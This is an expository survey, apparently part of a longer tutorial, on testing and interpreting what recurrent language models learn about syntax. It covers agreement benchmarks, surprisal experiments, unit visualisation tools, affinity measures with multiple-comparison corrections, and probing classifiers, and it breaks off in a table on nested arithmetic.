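| Words before the verb | Correct | Agree with first noun | Agree with latest noun | Always singular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
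| The key to the cabinet | is | is | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | **is** | **is** |
| The key to the cabinets | is | is | **are** | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are | **is** |
| The guards said the key | is | **are** | is | is |
| The guard said the keys to the cabinet | are | **is** | **is** | **is** |

The first-noun rule is correct in the first four rows, so testing more sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject cannot exclude it. The fifth row excludes it but is consistent with the latest-noun rule. Only the last row is inconsistent with all three rules.

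A network might also predict the right verb form by relying on which words tend to occur together. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". A network might choose "bark" because it occurs more often with "dogs" than with "neighbourhood", without using the structure of the sentence.

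### Sentences from Wikipedia

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, took their test sentences from Wikipedia. They looked for present-tense verbs, recorded whether each was singular or plural, and cut the sentence off just before the verb. This gave about 1.35 million examples, and they kept 90% for testing so that rare constructions would be well represented. They trained an LSTM with 50 hidden units directly on predicting the missing verb's number.

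The network was wrong 0.83% of the time, but a second LSTM that received only the common nouns of each sentence was wrong just 4.2% of the time. Around 95% of the cases therefore require little more than the sequence of nouns, so overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether the network uses syntax.

Linzen and colleagues then used a parser to sort the test sentences by the nouns between subject and verb. For singular subjects, the error rate was 0.4% with no noun in between, 0.7% when the last noun in between was also singular, and 6.5% when it was plural, making it a distractor. The latest-noun rule would get every distractor case wrong. The error rate rose slowly as distractors were added, reaching 17.6% with four, compared with 84% for the nouns-only network. The full network must therefore have used other words to identify the relevant noun.

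The cues the network used probably included function words. In sentences with a single distractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the clause and 25% when no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are also run-of-the-mill".

All these results come from a network that was given the right answers during training. When Linzen and colleagues instead trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word, as an ordinary language model does, its error rate was 6.78%, eight times as high, and it did worse than chance in the hardest cases. A much larger LSTM from Google, with 8,192 units in each of its two layers, was wrong in 28.5% of sentences with one distractor, little better than the small language model's 32.6% on the same sentences. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word does not provide enough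 evidence for a network to learn agreement.

Two papers contradicted this conclusion in 2018. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same test and found that LSTM language models do learn agreement if they have enough capacity. Gulordava and colleagues trained LSTM language models with 650 units per layer, and one of these approached the accuracy of the network trained directly on verb number on the Wikipedia test sentences. Limited capacity can explain why the 50-unit language model failed, but not why the Google model did, since it was far larger than the model that succeeded. Gulordava and colleagues suggest that careful tuning helped, but leave open which differences mattered. Failure on such a test is therefore evidence only about the network tested, rather than LSTMs in general.

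### Nonsense sentences in four languages

Gulordava and colleagues built grammatical but meaningless sentences so that the network could not rely on word meanings. They started from Universal Dependencies treebanks for Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian. A program collected pairs of words that are linked by a dependency, consistently agree in number, and have at least three words between them. It then made nine versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", where the network had to give "finds" a higher probability than "find".

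The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows. The LSTM figures are averages over five trained networks.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of original sentences | 119 | 41 | 373 | 442 |
| LSTM, original sentences | 92.1 | 81.0 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| LSTM limited to five words, nonsense | 78.0 | 58.2 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
| 5-gram model, nonsense | 52.8 | 43.4 | 61.7 | 56.8 |
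| More frequent form, nonsense | 54.1 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 54.0 |

A 5-gram model predicts each word from counts of sequences of up to five words. On nonsense sentences, it did about as well as choosing the more frequent form of the target word, so memorised word sequences cannot explain the LSTM's results.

The comparison with the restricted LSTM, which saw only five words at a time, is less favourable. In Hebrew and Russian, it came within about 3 percentage points of the full network. The agreeing words were on average only about four words apart, so both often fell within the five-word window. The evidence that the full network carries grammatical number over longer distances is stronger for Italian, where the gap was 7.5 points, and for English, where it was 16. However, the English figures are based on only 41 original sentences and two constructions.

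Replacing words with random ones also leaves one shortcut available. In the Italian phrase "un film inutile ma almeno festivo e giovanile" ("a useless but at least festive and youthful film"), "giovanile" has to agree in number with "inutile", but so does "festivo", which is closer to "giovanile". Because the replacement procedure preserves inflections, a network could copy the number of "festivo" in the nonsense version too.

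For Italian, Gulordava and colleagues also gave the sentences to native speakers, who saw each one up to the target word and chose between the two forms. The speakers were right on 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, compared with 92.1% and 85.5% for the LSTM. Nonsense lowered accuracy by about the same amount for both, so the drop is not evidence that the network depends on meaning more than people do. Some of the answers counted as errors were reasonable readings. In a phrase meaning "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both the speakers and the network tended to make "pedestrian" agree with "rules", which Italian word order allows.

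### Sentences from a small grammar

Treebanks contain few difficult sentences, so Marvin and Linzen wrote small context-free grammars without recursion, one for each construction. The simplest grammar has a rule that combines a determiner, a subject and a verb, and a list of words for each slot. A program generated every combination, producing about 350,000 pairs of English sentences. Constructions with two nouns appear in all four combinations of singular and plural.

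They scored whole sentences and tested two LSTMs, a 5-gram model and people recruited online. The second LSTM also learned to predict each word's supertag, a detailed grammatical category from an annotated corpus. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Construction | LSTM | LSTM with supertags | 5-gram | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author **laughs** | 94 | 100 | 79 | 96 |
| The bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 99 | 93 | 79 | 93 |
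| The farmer near the parents **smiles** | 57 | 69 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50 | 57 | 50 | 85 |
| The farmer that the parents **love** swims | 84 | 89 | 50 | 78 |

The plain LSTM's 99% in the second row rules out the first-noun rule, which would choose "smile" to match "bankers". However, its scores of 99% in that row and 57% in the next are not far from the 100% and 50% that the latest-noun rule would get.

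Separate figures for each combination of singular and plural are more informative. They are available for sentences such as "The author that the ministers like laughs", where the network has to predict the final verb.

| Main subject, embedded subject | LSTM | Latest noun | Always singular | Average of the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 83 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Singular, plural | 51 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
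| Plural, singular | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural, plural | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

An even mixture of the two rules would come close to the LSTM's scores. The match doesn't show that the network follows such a mixture, but it means these results give little reason to look for the main subject's number in the network's state at that verb. Marvin and Linzen similarly attribute the errors to the embedded subject together with a default preference for singular verbs.

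This LSTM used the same training corpus and main settings as Gulordava and colleagues' models, which did well on Wikipedia sentences. Marvin and Linzen think their own sentences were probably harder than those in the treebank. The scoring method may also have contributed to the LSTM's lower accuracy. In sentences with object relative clauses like the one above, the LSTM typically gave the grammatical verb a higher probability than the ungrammatical one, even though its whole-sentence accuracy was poor.

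Accuracy also depends on the verb, ranging in the simplest sentences from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) criticises such tests for using a few hand-chosen verbs. It tested a wider range and found that language models still made agreement errors on unlikely verbs, but mostly produced the correct form when verbs were weighted by their probability under the model. A network can therefore get agreement right reliably in the text it is likely to generate without having a rule that covers every verb.

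Simple models can also expose flaws in the pairs. On negative polarity items, Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model scored 6%, far below chance, probably because "most students" is a more common phrase than "no students". The LSTM's 40% on the same pairs is hard to interpret because word frequency favours the ungrammatical sentence.

### Surprisal as a substitute for reading time

Psycholinguists measure how long people take to read each word, and words with a high surprisal tend to take longer. In *RNNs as psycholinguistic subjects*, Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2018) applied the same experimental designs to one of Gulordava and colleagues' LSTMs and to Google's large one, measuring surprisal instead of reading time. This let them test the networks' expectations about structure as well as choices between two verb forms.

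One experiment used 29 sets of sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". Readers first take "brought" as the main verb and have to revise this at "tripped", since the sentence means that someone brought the woman the sandwich. Two changes prevent the mistake. One is to insert "who was" before "brought", and the other is to replace "brought" with "given", which cannot be a main verb here. If S stands for the surprisal at "tripped", the effect of interest is

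$$[S(\text{brought}) - S(\text{who was brought})] - [S(\text{given}) - S(\text{who was given})]$$

The second bracket measures how much leaving out "who was" raises the surprisal when the verb form is unambiguous. Subtracting it leaves the increase due to the ambiguity. This difference was positive in both networks, as it would be for human readers. But the second bracket was also positive, which means both networks used "given" as only a partial cue to a relative clause, when it should have been enough.

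Another experiment showed that both networks predict a second clause after an opening such as "As the doctor studied the textbook". In Gulordava and colleagues' network, this prediction was weaker when the subject of the first clause had longer and more complex modifiers. A stack-based parser would keep track of the unfinished sentence regardless of such modifiers.

Pronouns gave a different result. In "The lumberjack who is related to the hairdresser cut herself", "herself" has to refer to the lumberjack. Futrell and colleagues chose occupations with strong gender stereotypes and measured the surprisal of "himself" and "herself". Only the Google model reliably associated the occupations with the pronouns. In that model, "hairdresser" inside the relative clause lowered the surprisal of "herself" by as much as "hairdresser" in subject position. In both networks, the word "no" inside a relative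 clause also made a later "ever" less surprising, although "no" does not license "ever" from that position. People show some of this effect too, but in the networks it might reflect a rule that any earlier negative word permits "ever". A network can therefore follow the grammar in one respect and not in another, so each linguistic property needs its own behavioural test.

### Larger test sets and separate conditions

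Later benchmarks cover many more constructions. BLiMP, a large set of English minimal pairs from 2020, uses templates, as Marvin and Linzen did. According to the review *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), its creators used it to compare LSTMs and transformers and treated average accuracy across constructions as a measure of linguistic knowledge.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 101 languages and more than 128,000 pairs, all about agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. A program finds a subject and its verb in a Universal Dependencies treebank, then looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender in the treebanks or in UniMorph, a database of inflected words.

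Between these steps, the program checks that the wrong form is ungrammatical in that language. When a plural subject precedes its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in the Dutch treebanks but only 16.1% in the Turkish ones, because plural marking on Turkish verbs is optional. A Turkish pair based on a plural subject would penalise a model for choosing the more common of two correct sentences, so the program discards such cases.

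Jumelet and colleagues tested 42 large language models, from families including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, and a set of smaller single-language models called Goldfish. None were recurrent networks, though the test works on any model that assigns probabilities to sentences. The two best large models averaged 90.2%. Distractors reduced the margin by which models favoured the correct sentence, but the distance between subject and verb did not. The margin also shrank when the tokenizer split the correct verb into more pieces than the incorrect one, so some errors may come from tokenization rather than grammar.

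An average can also hide how a model arrives at its score. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested small transformers called PolyPythia at successive points in training, using sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". They had ten versions of each model size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and plotted each combination of singular and plural separately. Early in training, the models almost always gave "is" a higher probability than "are", but for most other verbs they favoured the plural, which is the more frequent form. Accuracy with "are" then rose sharply for plural subjects, except where a singular distractor preceded the verb, while accuracy with "is" fell for singular subjects followed by a plural distractor. Later, accuracy improved in every condition.

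The first two stages resemble the "always singular" and "latest noun" columns in the earlier table of rules. The overall average barely changed during much of this period, because gains in some conditions offset losses in others. Michaelov and Arnett describe their analysis as exploratory, and recurrent networks may not go through the same stages. But the method applies equally well to recurrent networks, and a researcher with several saved versions of an LSTM could use it to choose one that no longer behaves like either rule.

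### The same predictions from different computations

A network may be as accurate as people and still process sentences differently. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM was more accurate than people on agreement inside object relative clauses (84% against 78%) but far less accurate on agreement across them (50% against 85%). They suggest that nouns close to the verb interfere with agreement in the network, whereas in people a noun's grammatical role matters more. Current language models can match or exceed human accuracy on agreement in nested sentences, but Lappin (2026) argues in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that they process language differently, partly because they retain far more of the preceding text than people do.

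Two systems could agree on every test and still represent number differently. A network's hidden state might hold a general mark of plural subjects or only a trace of the word "keys". Either kind of network could pass even the nonsense sentences, because the random nouns are real words whose number it could have learned. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine their hidden states.

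## Finding units whose activity follows a linguistic label

The simplest way to examine a hidden state is to print a text, colour each character according to the value of one unit, and look for a pattern. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this with LSTMs trained to predict the next character. Their corpora were *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of mostly plain English, and 6.2 million characters of source code from the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by values from the cell state and called each coordinate of that state a cell.

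### Cells that a person can recognise

One cell tracked line length: its value was high at the start of a line and fell slowly with each character until the next newline. Other cells turned on inside quotation marks, inside the parentheses after an `if`, or inside comments and strings, and the value of one increased with the code's indentation depth.

The quote cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, even though the error signal passed back through only 100 characters during training. No update could therefore directly link a closing quotation mark to an opening one more than 100 characters earlier. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that such cells first develop on shorter passages and then generalise to longer ones.

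The networks' predictions are consistent with their using these cells. Karpathy and colleagues compared an LSTM with a model based on counts of character sequences, which could use only the last 20 characters. The LSTM gave newlines in the novel a much higher probability. Newlines come about 70 characters apart, so a cell that tracks line length would help predict them. The LSTM also did better on closing braces in the kernel code, by a margin that grew until the opening brace was about 60 characters back and then shrank. But nobody switched off the line-length cell to see whether the newline predictions got worse, so the network may predict newlines by other means.

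Karpathy informally estimated that only about 5% of the cells had, like these, learned something he could interpret, and that a large portion of the rest did nothing recognisable. The figure depends on what the observer thinks to look for, because a cell that followed a property with no familiar name would count as uninterpretable. The examples all concern things visible on the page, such as punctuation, line breaks and indentation, rather than grammatical categories like "plural subject".

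The gates give some information about memory without any labels. Karpathy and colleagues found no cells whose forget gate was consistently below 0.1, but several whose forget gate was above 0.9 almost all the time. These cells kept nearly everything, so they could carry a value across many characters, though the gates don't show what the value stood for.

### Starting from a phrase

Colouring text works only if the researcher happens to pick the right cell and a passage that shows what it does. LSTMVis, by Strobelt and colleagues, lets the user choose a phrase first and then find the relevant units.

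The user first marks a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold ℓ. The program then collects every unit whose value is at least ℓ at every word of the phrase. If the phrase runs from word a to word b, and h_{t,c} is the value of unit c after word t, this set of "on" units is

$$S_1 = \{\,c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\,\}$$

Raising the threshold leaves fewer units in the set. The user can also require the units to be off at the word just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are on nearly everywhere.

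Next, the program searches the corpus for other passages with a similar set of "on" units. It forms the set S₂ for each candidate passage and ranks the candidates by how many units S₂ shares with S₁. Ties go to the passage with fewer additional units. For example, if units 3, 17 and 42 are on for the user's phrase, a passage where exactly these three are on ranks above one where unit 88 is also on, and both rank above one where only 3 and 17 are on.

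LSTMVis shows the 50 best matches, one per row, and can colour each word by an annotation such as its part-of-speech tag. The search uses only the network's states, so the annotation is an independent check on what the matches have in common.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language of nested brackets up to four levels deep, in which each digit gives the nesting level at its position. They marked the two characters "(4" and found several units that were on at the fourth level. These units were also on in an empty pair of brackets, which contains no digit, so they were not only detecting the digit 4.

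They then trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word of the Penn Treebank. When they marked the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" and required the units to turn off at its last word, the matches were all noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they marked "has invited", the matches were the beginnings of various verb phrases. Outside the tool, they computed the set of "on" units for every multi-word phrase in a hand-annotated part of the treebank and plotted the sets with principal component analysis. Noun phrases and verb phrases formed separate groups.

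Strobelt and colleagues write that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis and is meant to provide clues for further analysis. One reason for caution is that the 50 best matches come from the top of a very long ranking. If the units were on in only one noun phrase in twenty, the 50 best matches could still all be noun phrases, and the user would never see the ones the units missed. The user can also try other thresholds and phrases until the matches look convincing. The plot avoids both problems because it covers every phrase, but it does not rule out a simpler explanation. Noun phrases consist largely of determiners, adjectives and nouns, while verb phrases consist largely of verbs and adverbs, so a network that recorded only the class of each word would also separate the two kinds of phrase.

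Their experience with single units agrees with Karpathy's estimate. In text, they rarely found an interpretable unit, apart from units for quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were easier to interpret in a network they trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some turned on at the start of a standard chord progression and stayed on until it resolved.

### Starting from words

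Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, described each unit by the words that change it most. Their tool, RNNVis, averages the change in a unit over all the places where a word occurs. For an LSTM it uses the cell state, so the expected response of unit i to word w is

$$\hat{s}_i(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t\,:\,w_t = w} \left(c_{t,i} - c_{t-1,i}\right)$$

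where N_w is the number of times that w occurs. The description of a unit is then a list of the words with the largest responses, positive or negative.

In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar responses across the cells, while "for" produced a very different pattern. RNNVis sorts words and units into matching clusters, and one cluster of words consisted roughly of prepositions. Users can colour the words by part of speech to see whether the clusters follow grammatical classes. But Ming and colleagues found that almost every word changed nearly every unit, and that a single unit could respond strongly to many words, so a short list of words leaves out much of what a unit does.

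Expected responses are also a poor way to find memory. A cell that stored the plural number of "keys" through "to the cabinet" would change at "keys" and then stay constant, so its list would contain plural nouns but wouldn't show that the cell remembers anything. Plate's warning about Elman's averages also partly applies, since some of the similarity between "he" and "she" may come from the words before them.

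### Measures of affinity

Sellam and colleagues plotted the activity of four units of a network while it read the start of a database query. One unit seemed to dip at spaces, a second seemed to mirror it, and a third tended to be active within the words FROM and "table". They call these observations guesses based on a small string. To test a guess on a large corpus, a researcher turns it into a hypothesis function and computes the function's affinity score with every unit.

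The most common score for a single unit is Pearson's correlation. If u_t is the unit's activity at symbol t, h_t is the value of the hypothesis function, and the bars denote averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})(h_t - \bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar{u})^2 \, \sum_t (h_t - \bar{h})^2}}$$

The result lies between −1 and 1. Take the string `((1+2))` again, with invented activations for one unit:

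| | ( | ( | 1 | + | 2 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Inside the inner brackets | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither first nor last character | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The activations average 0.629 and the label averages 0.714. The sum in the numerator is 0.957, and the two sums in the denominator are 0.674 and 1.429, so

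$$r = \frac{0.957}{\sqrt{0.674 \times 1.429}} \approx 0.98$$

The last two rows of the table are identical, so the score of 0.98 supports the hypothesis that the unit marks the inner brackets no more than the hypothesis that it is on everywhere except at the two ends of the string. No other measure could distinguish the two, because every measure uses only the activations and the label, which are the same for both. More strings of the same shape, such as `((3+4))`, wouldn't help either, but a string such as `(1+(2))` would, because the first hypothesis gives 0001110 and the second gives 0111110.

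Correlation suits a unit whose activity rises or falls steadily with a property such as nesting depth or the number of characters since the last newline. A unit can track the property with either a positive or a negative correlation. The line-length cell described above, for example, would have a strongly negative correlation with that number of characters.

Correlation can miss a unit entirely if the relation goes in both directions. Suppose a unit takes the value −1 at every opening bracket, 1 at every closing bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the hypothesis is "this character is a bracket". On `((1+2))` the activations are −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and the label is 1100011. The positive and negative values cancel out, and r is exactly 0, although the activation always reveals whether the character is a bracket. Mutual information detects this relation:

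$$I(U;H) = \sum_{u,h} p(u,h)\,\log_2 \frac{p(u,h)}{p(u)\,p(h)}$$

Mutual information measures how many bits of uncertainty about the label disappear once the activation is known. Here it is 0.985 bits, which is all of the label's uncertainty. It also works for labels with many unordered values, such as part-of-speech tags. But real activations are continuous, and the usual way to estimate their probabilities is to sort them into bins. The score then depends on the choice of bins, and it is too high when there are many bins and little text.

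Jaccard overlap compares two sets of positions: A, where the unit's activity is above a threshold, and B, where the label is 1.

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the activations in the table above give J = 1. With a threshold of 0.75, the unit counts as off at "+", and J falls to 4/5. This measure suits rare labels and units that behave like switches. If a label applies to 10 words in 1,000, a unit that never turns on matches the label on 99% of the words, but its Jaccard overlap is 0 because the measure ignores positions where both are off.

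These three measures score one unit at a time. When a property is spread over many units, each of them may score poorly although together they determine the label. Logistic regression gives every unit a weight and combines them:

$$P(h_t = 1) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j w_j\, u_{j,t}\Big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function used in the LSTM's gates, u_{j,t} is the activity of unit j, and b is a constant. The sparse version fits the weights by minimising the surprisal of the correct labels plus a penalty, λ Σ|w_j|. The penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, and the units with non-zero weights form the group. DeepBase reports each unit's weight and a score for the whole group, usually F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds).

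The weights are easy to misread. If two units carry the same information, the penalty may give one of them a weight of zero, so a zero weight doesn't show that a unit is unrelated to the property. A larger λ leaves fewer units with nonzero weights. A weight also depends on the scale of the unit's activity, since a unit with small values needs a larger weight to have the same effect as one with large values.

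### A translation network

Sellam and colleagues applied these measures to a publicly available network that translates English into German. Its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, has two LSTM layers of 500 units each. Belinkov and colleagues had reported in 2017 that a classifier could predict the part-of-speech tags of English words from the encoder activity of such networks, and had concluded that the networks learn these tags as a by-product of translation.

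To see whether DeepBase would give the same result as Belinkov and colleagues' own programs, Sellam and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,823 sentences, tagged automatically using a set of 46 tags, and tested it on 544 others. They compared the precision for each tag, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, excluding tags that covered less than 1.5% of the data.

The two analyses ran on different networks. Belinkov and colleagues' programs needed an older software library, so Sellam and colleagues trained a second translator for them with the same architecture and data. The correlation therefore shows that roughly the same tags were easy or hard to predict in two separately trained networks. It doesn't show that similar units were responsible. Some of the agreement may also come from the tags, because a tag that covers a few unambiguous words is easy to predict from any representation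 that identifies the word. (Control tasks, which give words arbitrary labels, measure how much a classifier can achieve in this way.)

A comparison with an untrained network is more informative. Sellam and colleagues added seven phrase labels, such as noun phrase and verb phrase, and ran two searches on both the trained network and the same architecture with its initial random weights.

The first search computed correlations for single units. In the trained network, some units correlated highly with simple features such as full stops and commas, and one followed the length of the sentence. No unit in the untrained network had a high correlation.

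The second search fitted a logistic regression to all 1,000 encoder units together. The untrained network did well on some simple features, including full stops, but poorly on almost everything more abstract. The trained network did far better on past-tense verbs, adverbs, numerals, noun phrases and verb phrases.

Full stops show why it is useful to search for both single units and groups of units. Even in a network with random weights, the state contains information about whether the last word was a full stop. This information is spread over many units, so no single unit correlates with it, but a classifier can combine the units to detect it. A high group score for full stops is therefore not evidence of learning, but a single unit devoted to them is. For noun phrases and verb phrases, the gap between the trained and random networks is evidence that training added something. That may not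 be a representation of phrases, because training also changes how the network represents individual words, and word classes alone predict much about where phrases occur.

Sellam and colleagues also fitted sparse regressions to each layer separately. For most labels, the first layer gave higher F1 scores and larger groups than the second. The groups in the second layer varied greatly in size:

| Label | Units with a non-zero weight (of 500) |
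|---|---|
| Verbs | 372 |
| Coordinating conjunctions ("and", "or", "but") | 62 |
| Punctuation such as "." | 9 |

Verbs are a large and varied class, and a classifier that has to separate thousands of them from every other word will make some use of most of the units, so the count of 372 does not mean that the layer has 372 verb detectors. Punctuation marks are few and very frequent, so a handful of units is enough to identify them. The counts would change with the size of the penalty, and one unit can belong to many groups. Still, the counts suggest that a search for single units would find the network's representation of punctuation but miss its representation of verbs.

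### A network that completes database queries

Sellam and colleagues also examined the SQL network whose 190 hypotheses come from a grammar of the query language. It reads a window of 30 characters and predicts the next one. Training lasted 13 passes through the data, and they saved copies before training, after the first pass and after the fourth. These copies predicted 1.1%, 41% and 45% of characters correctly.

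The hypotheses with the highest F1 scores corresponded to basic clauses of SQL, and the network appeared to have learned them by the end of the first pass. Sellam and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned parts of the grammar rather than arbitrary character sequences. The scores fit that view, but also a simpler one. The keyword ORDER scored higher than the ordering expression that follows it, and a network that recognised the keyword and remembered it for a few characters would match much of the expression's span without representing the grammar rule.

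The parser labels whole queries, but the network receives only a 30-character window at a time. If a clause is long, the keyword that opened it may lie outside the window, and the network then cannot determine which clause it is in. Some of the errors on long clauses may therefore come from the missing keyword rather than a failure to learn the grammar.

### How many matches come from chance

With 512 units and 190 hypotheses, this search has 97,280 pairs to score. If no unit tracks any of the properties and a researcher tests every pair at the 1% significance level, about 970 pairs will pass by chance, assuming the tests are valid. A long table of these pairs could convince readers that the units detect grammar rules.

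Sellam and colleagues acknowledge that searches like theirs can produce false positives for this reason. Ranking the pairs by score instead of testing them doesn't avoid the problem, because the best of many random scores can be high. In a text of 100 independent symbols, the highest of 97,280 chance correlations would typically be above 0.4. Inspection by eye has the same problem, and nobody knows how many cells and passages the observer looked at before finding a good one.

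Longer texts make large chance correlations rarer, but they also let weaker correlations reach statistical significance. The default SQL experiment has 890,880 activations per unit. With that many independent observations, a correlation of about 0.003 would be significant at the 1% level, even though the unit's activity would provide almost no information about the label. The size of a score therefore matters as well as its significance.

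The observations are not independent either. The windows start five characters apart, so the same character can appear in six of them. Even without this overlap, neighbouring characters have similar activations and labels. A unit that holds its value for 50 characters and a label that covers a 50-character clause provide closer to one observation than to 50. A test that ignores this will accept far more than 1% of chance matches.

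One standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 1% across 97,280 pairs, each pair has to pass at a level of about one in ten million. This strict threshold may discard weak but real matches.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts some false positives and limits their expected share. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

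$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

The k pairs with the smallest p-values then count as matches. On average, at most a share q of them are false if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of dependence. With q = 5%, the procedure would accept 2,000 pairs if the 2,000th smallest p-value were no higher than about 0.001. Both corrections assume valid p-values, so neither fixes a test that treats neighbouring symbols as independent.

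A permutation test deals with both problems. The researcher shifts the labels along the text by a random distance. This keeps their long runs of 0s and 1s but misaligns them with the words they describe. All 97,280 scores are then due to chance, and the researcher records the highest. After repeating this 1,000 times, the researcher compares the scores from the original labels with the recorded maxima. A score above 99% of these maxima is unlikely to be high only because so many scores were compared.

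Dividing the data is often simpler. The researcher searches one set of sentences, picks the ten best unit-label pairs, and tests only those ten on new sentences. At the 1% level, chance would then produce 0.1 false positives on average. Overlapping windows from the same queries would not count as new sentences.

The untrained translation network is another useful control, since it went through the same search with the same number of comparisons and produced no high correlations. It is imperfect because training can make units hold their values for longer, and such units have larger chance correlations with labels that cover long phrases.

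Sellam and colleagues recommend following up high scores by ablating the units, or by changing the input and measuring how much the units react, for instance when "and" is replaced with "or" or "chicken". These checks are necessary because statistical corrections only rule out chance. The invented unit's activity could correlate significantly with the inner brackets across a million strings like `((1+2))`, and the unit might still respond only to the two ends of the string.

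## Training classifiers to read linguistic labels from the state

The logistic regressions that DeepBase fits to groups of units are simple probes. Any probe's scores are hard to interpret, because the probe itself learns from the labels and may produce them in a way the network does not.

### From treebank to score

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on an annotated corpus, and saves its state after each word together with the word's label. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from these states, and tests it on states from new sentences. If the weights weren't frozen, training on the labels would also change the network, and the probe might find information that wasn't there before.

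A linear probe for labels such as part-of-speech tags multiplies the state by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b and applies a softmax:

$$P(y_t = k \mid h_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_t + b)_k$$

If the label is a number, such as nesting depth, the probe is a linear regression. Some researchers add a hidden layer between the state and the label. The probe can then extract properties that no linear formula can, but it can also compute properties that the network itself never computed.

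A dependency tree describes pairs of words, so it needs another kind of probe. Kulmizev and colleagues compared annotation schemes with the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. Its linear map is a matrix B, and its target is d_T(i, j), the number of links between words i and j in the tree. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, write the training objective as

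$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|$$

where |s| is the length of sentence s. To recover a tree, a program connects all the words with the set of links that has the smallest total distance. The score is the share of the treebank's links in that set, ignoring their direction.

Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit any tree exactly, by giving each link its own perpendicular direction. In the UD tree of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is one link from "table", and "cabinet" is one link from "keys" and two from "table". Placing "table" at (0, 0), "keys" at (1, 0) and "cabinet" at (1, 1) gives squared distances of 1, 1 and 2, which match the tree. Unsquared distances cannot fit a tree in which a word has three or more neighbours, because that word would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them,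 which is impossible unless two of the neighbours are in the same place.

### Two ways to do nested arithmetic

A probe can also test a whole procedure, if the researcher can write down which values the procedure would hold after each symbol. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, did this for fully bracketed sums of whole numbers from −10 to 10. ("Diagnostic classifier" is their name for a probe.)

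They trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 GRUs, each with 15 hidden units, to predict the value of an expression from the final state. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the test expressions contained up to nine, or 33 symbols including operators and brackets. Most GRUs generalised well, and their error rose slowly with length. The simple networks did worse, and three failed even on short expressions.

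There are at least two ways to compute the answer from left to right. The recursive procedure works out each pair of brackets separately. At an opening bracket, it stores the result so far and the operator before the bracket, then starts again from 0. When the bracket closes, it combines the result inside the brackets with the stored one. The cumulative procedure keeps a single running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It stores no partial results but must track whether to add or subtract the next number. Hupkes and colleagues call this the mode. Hupkes (2020), in *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, writes out both procedures for the expression below.

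| Symbol read | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
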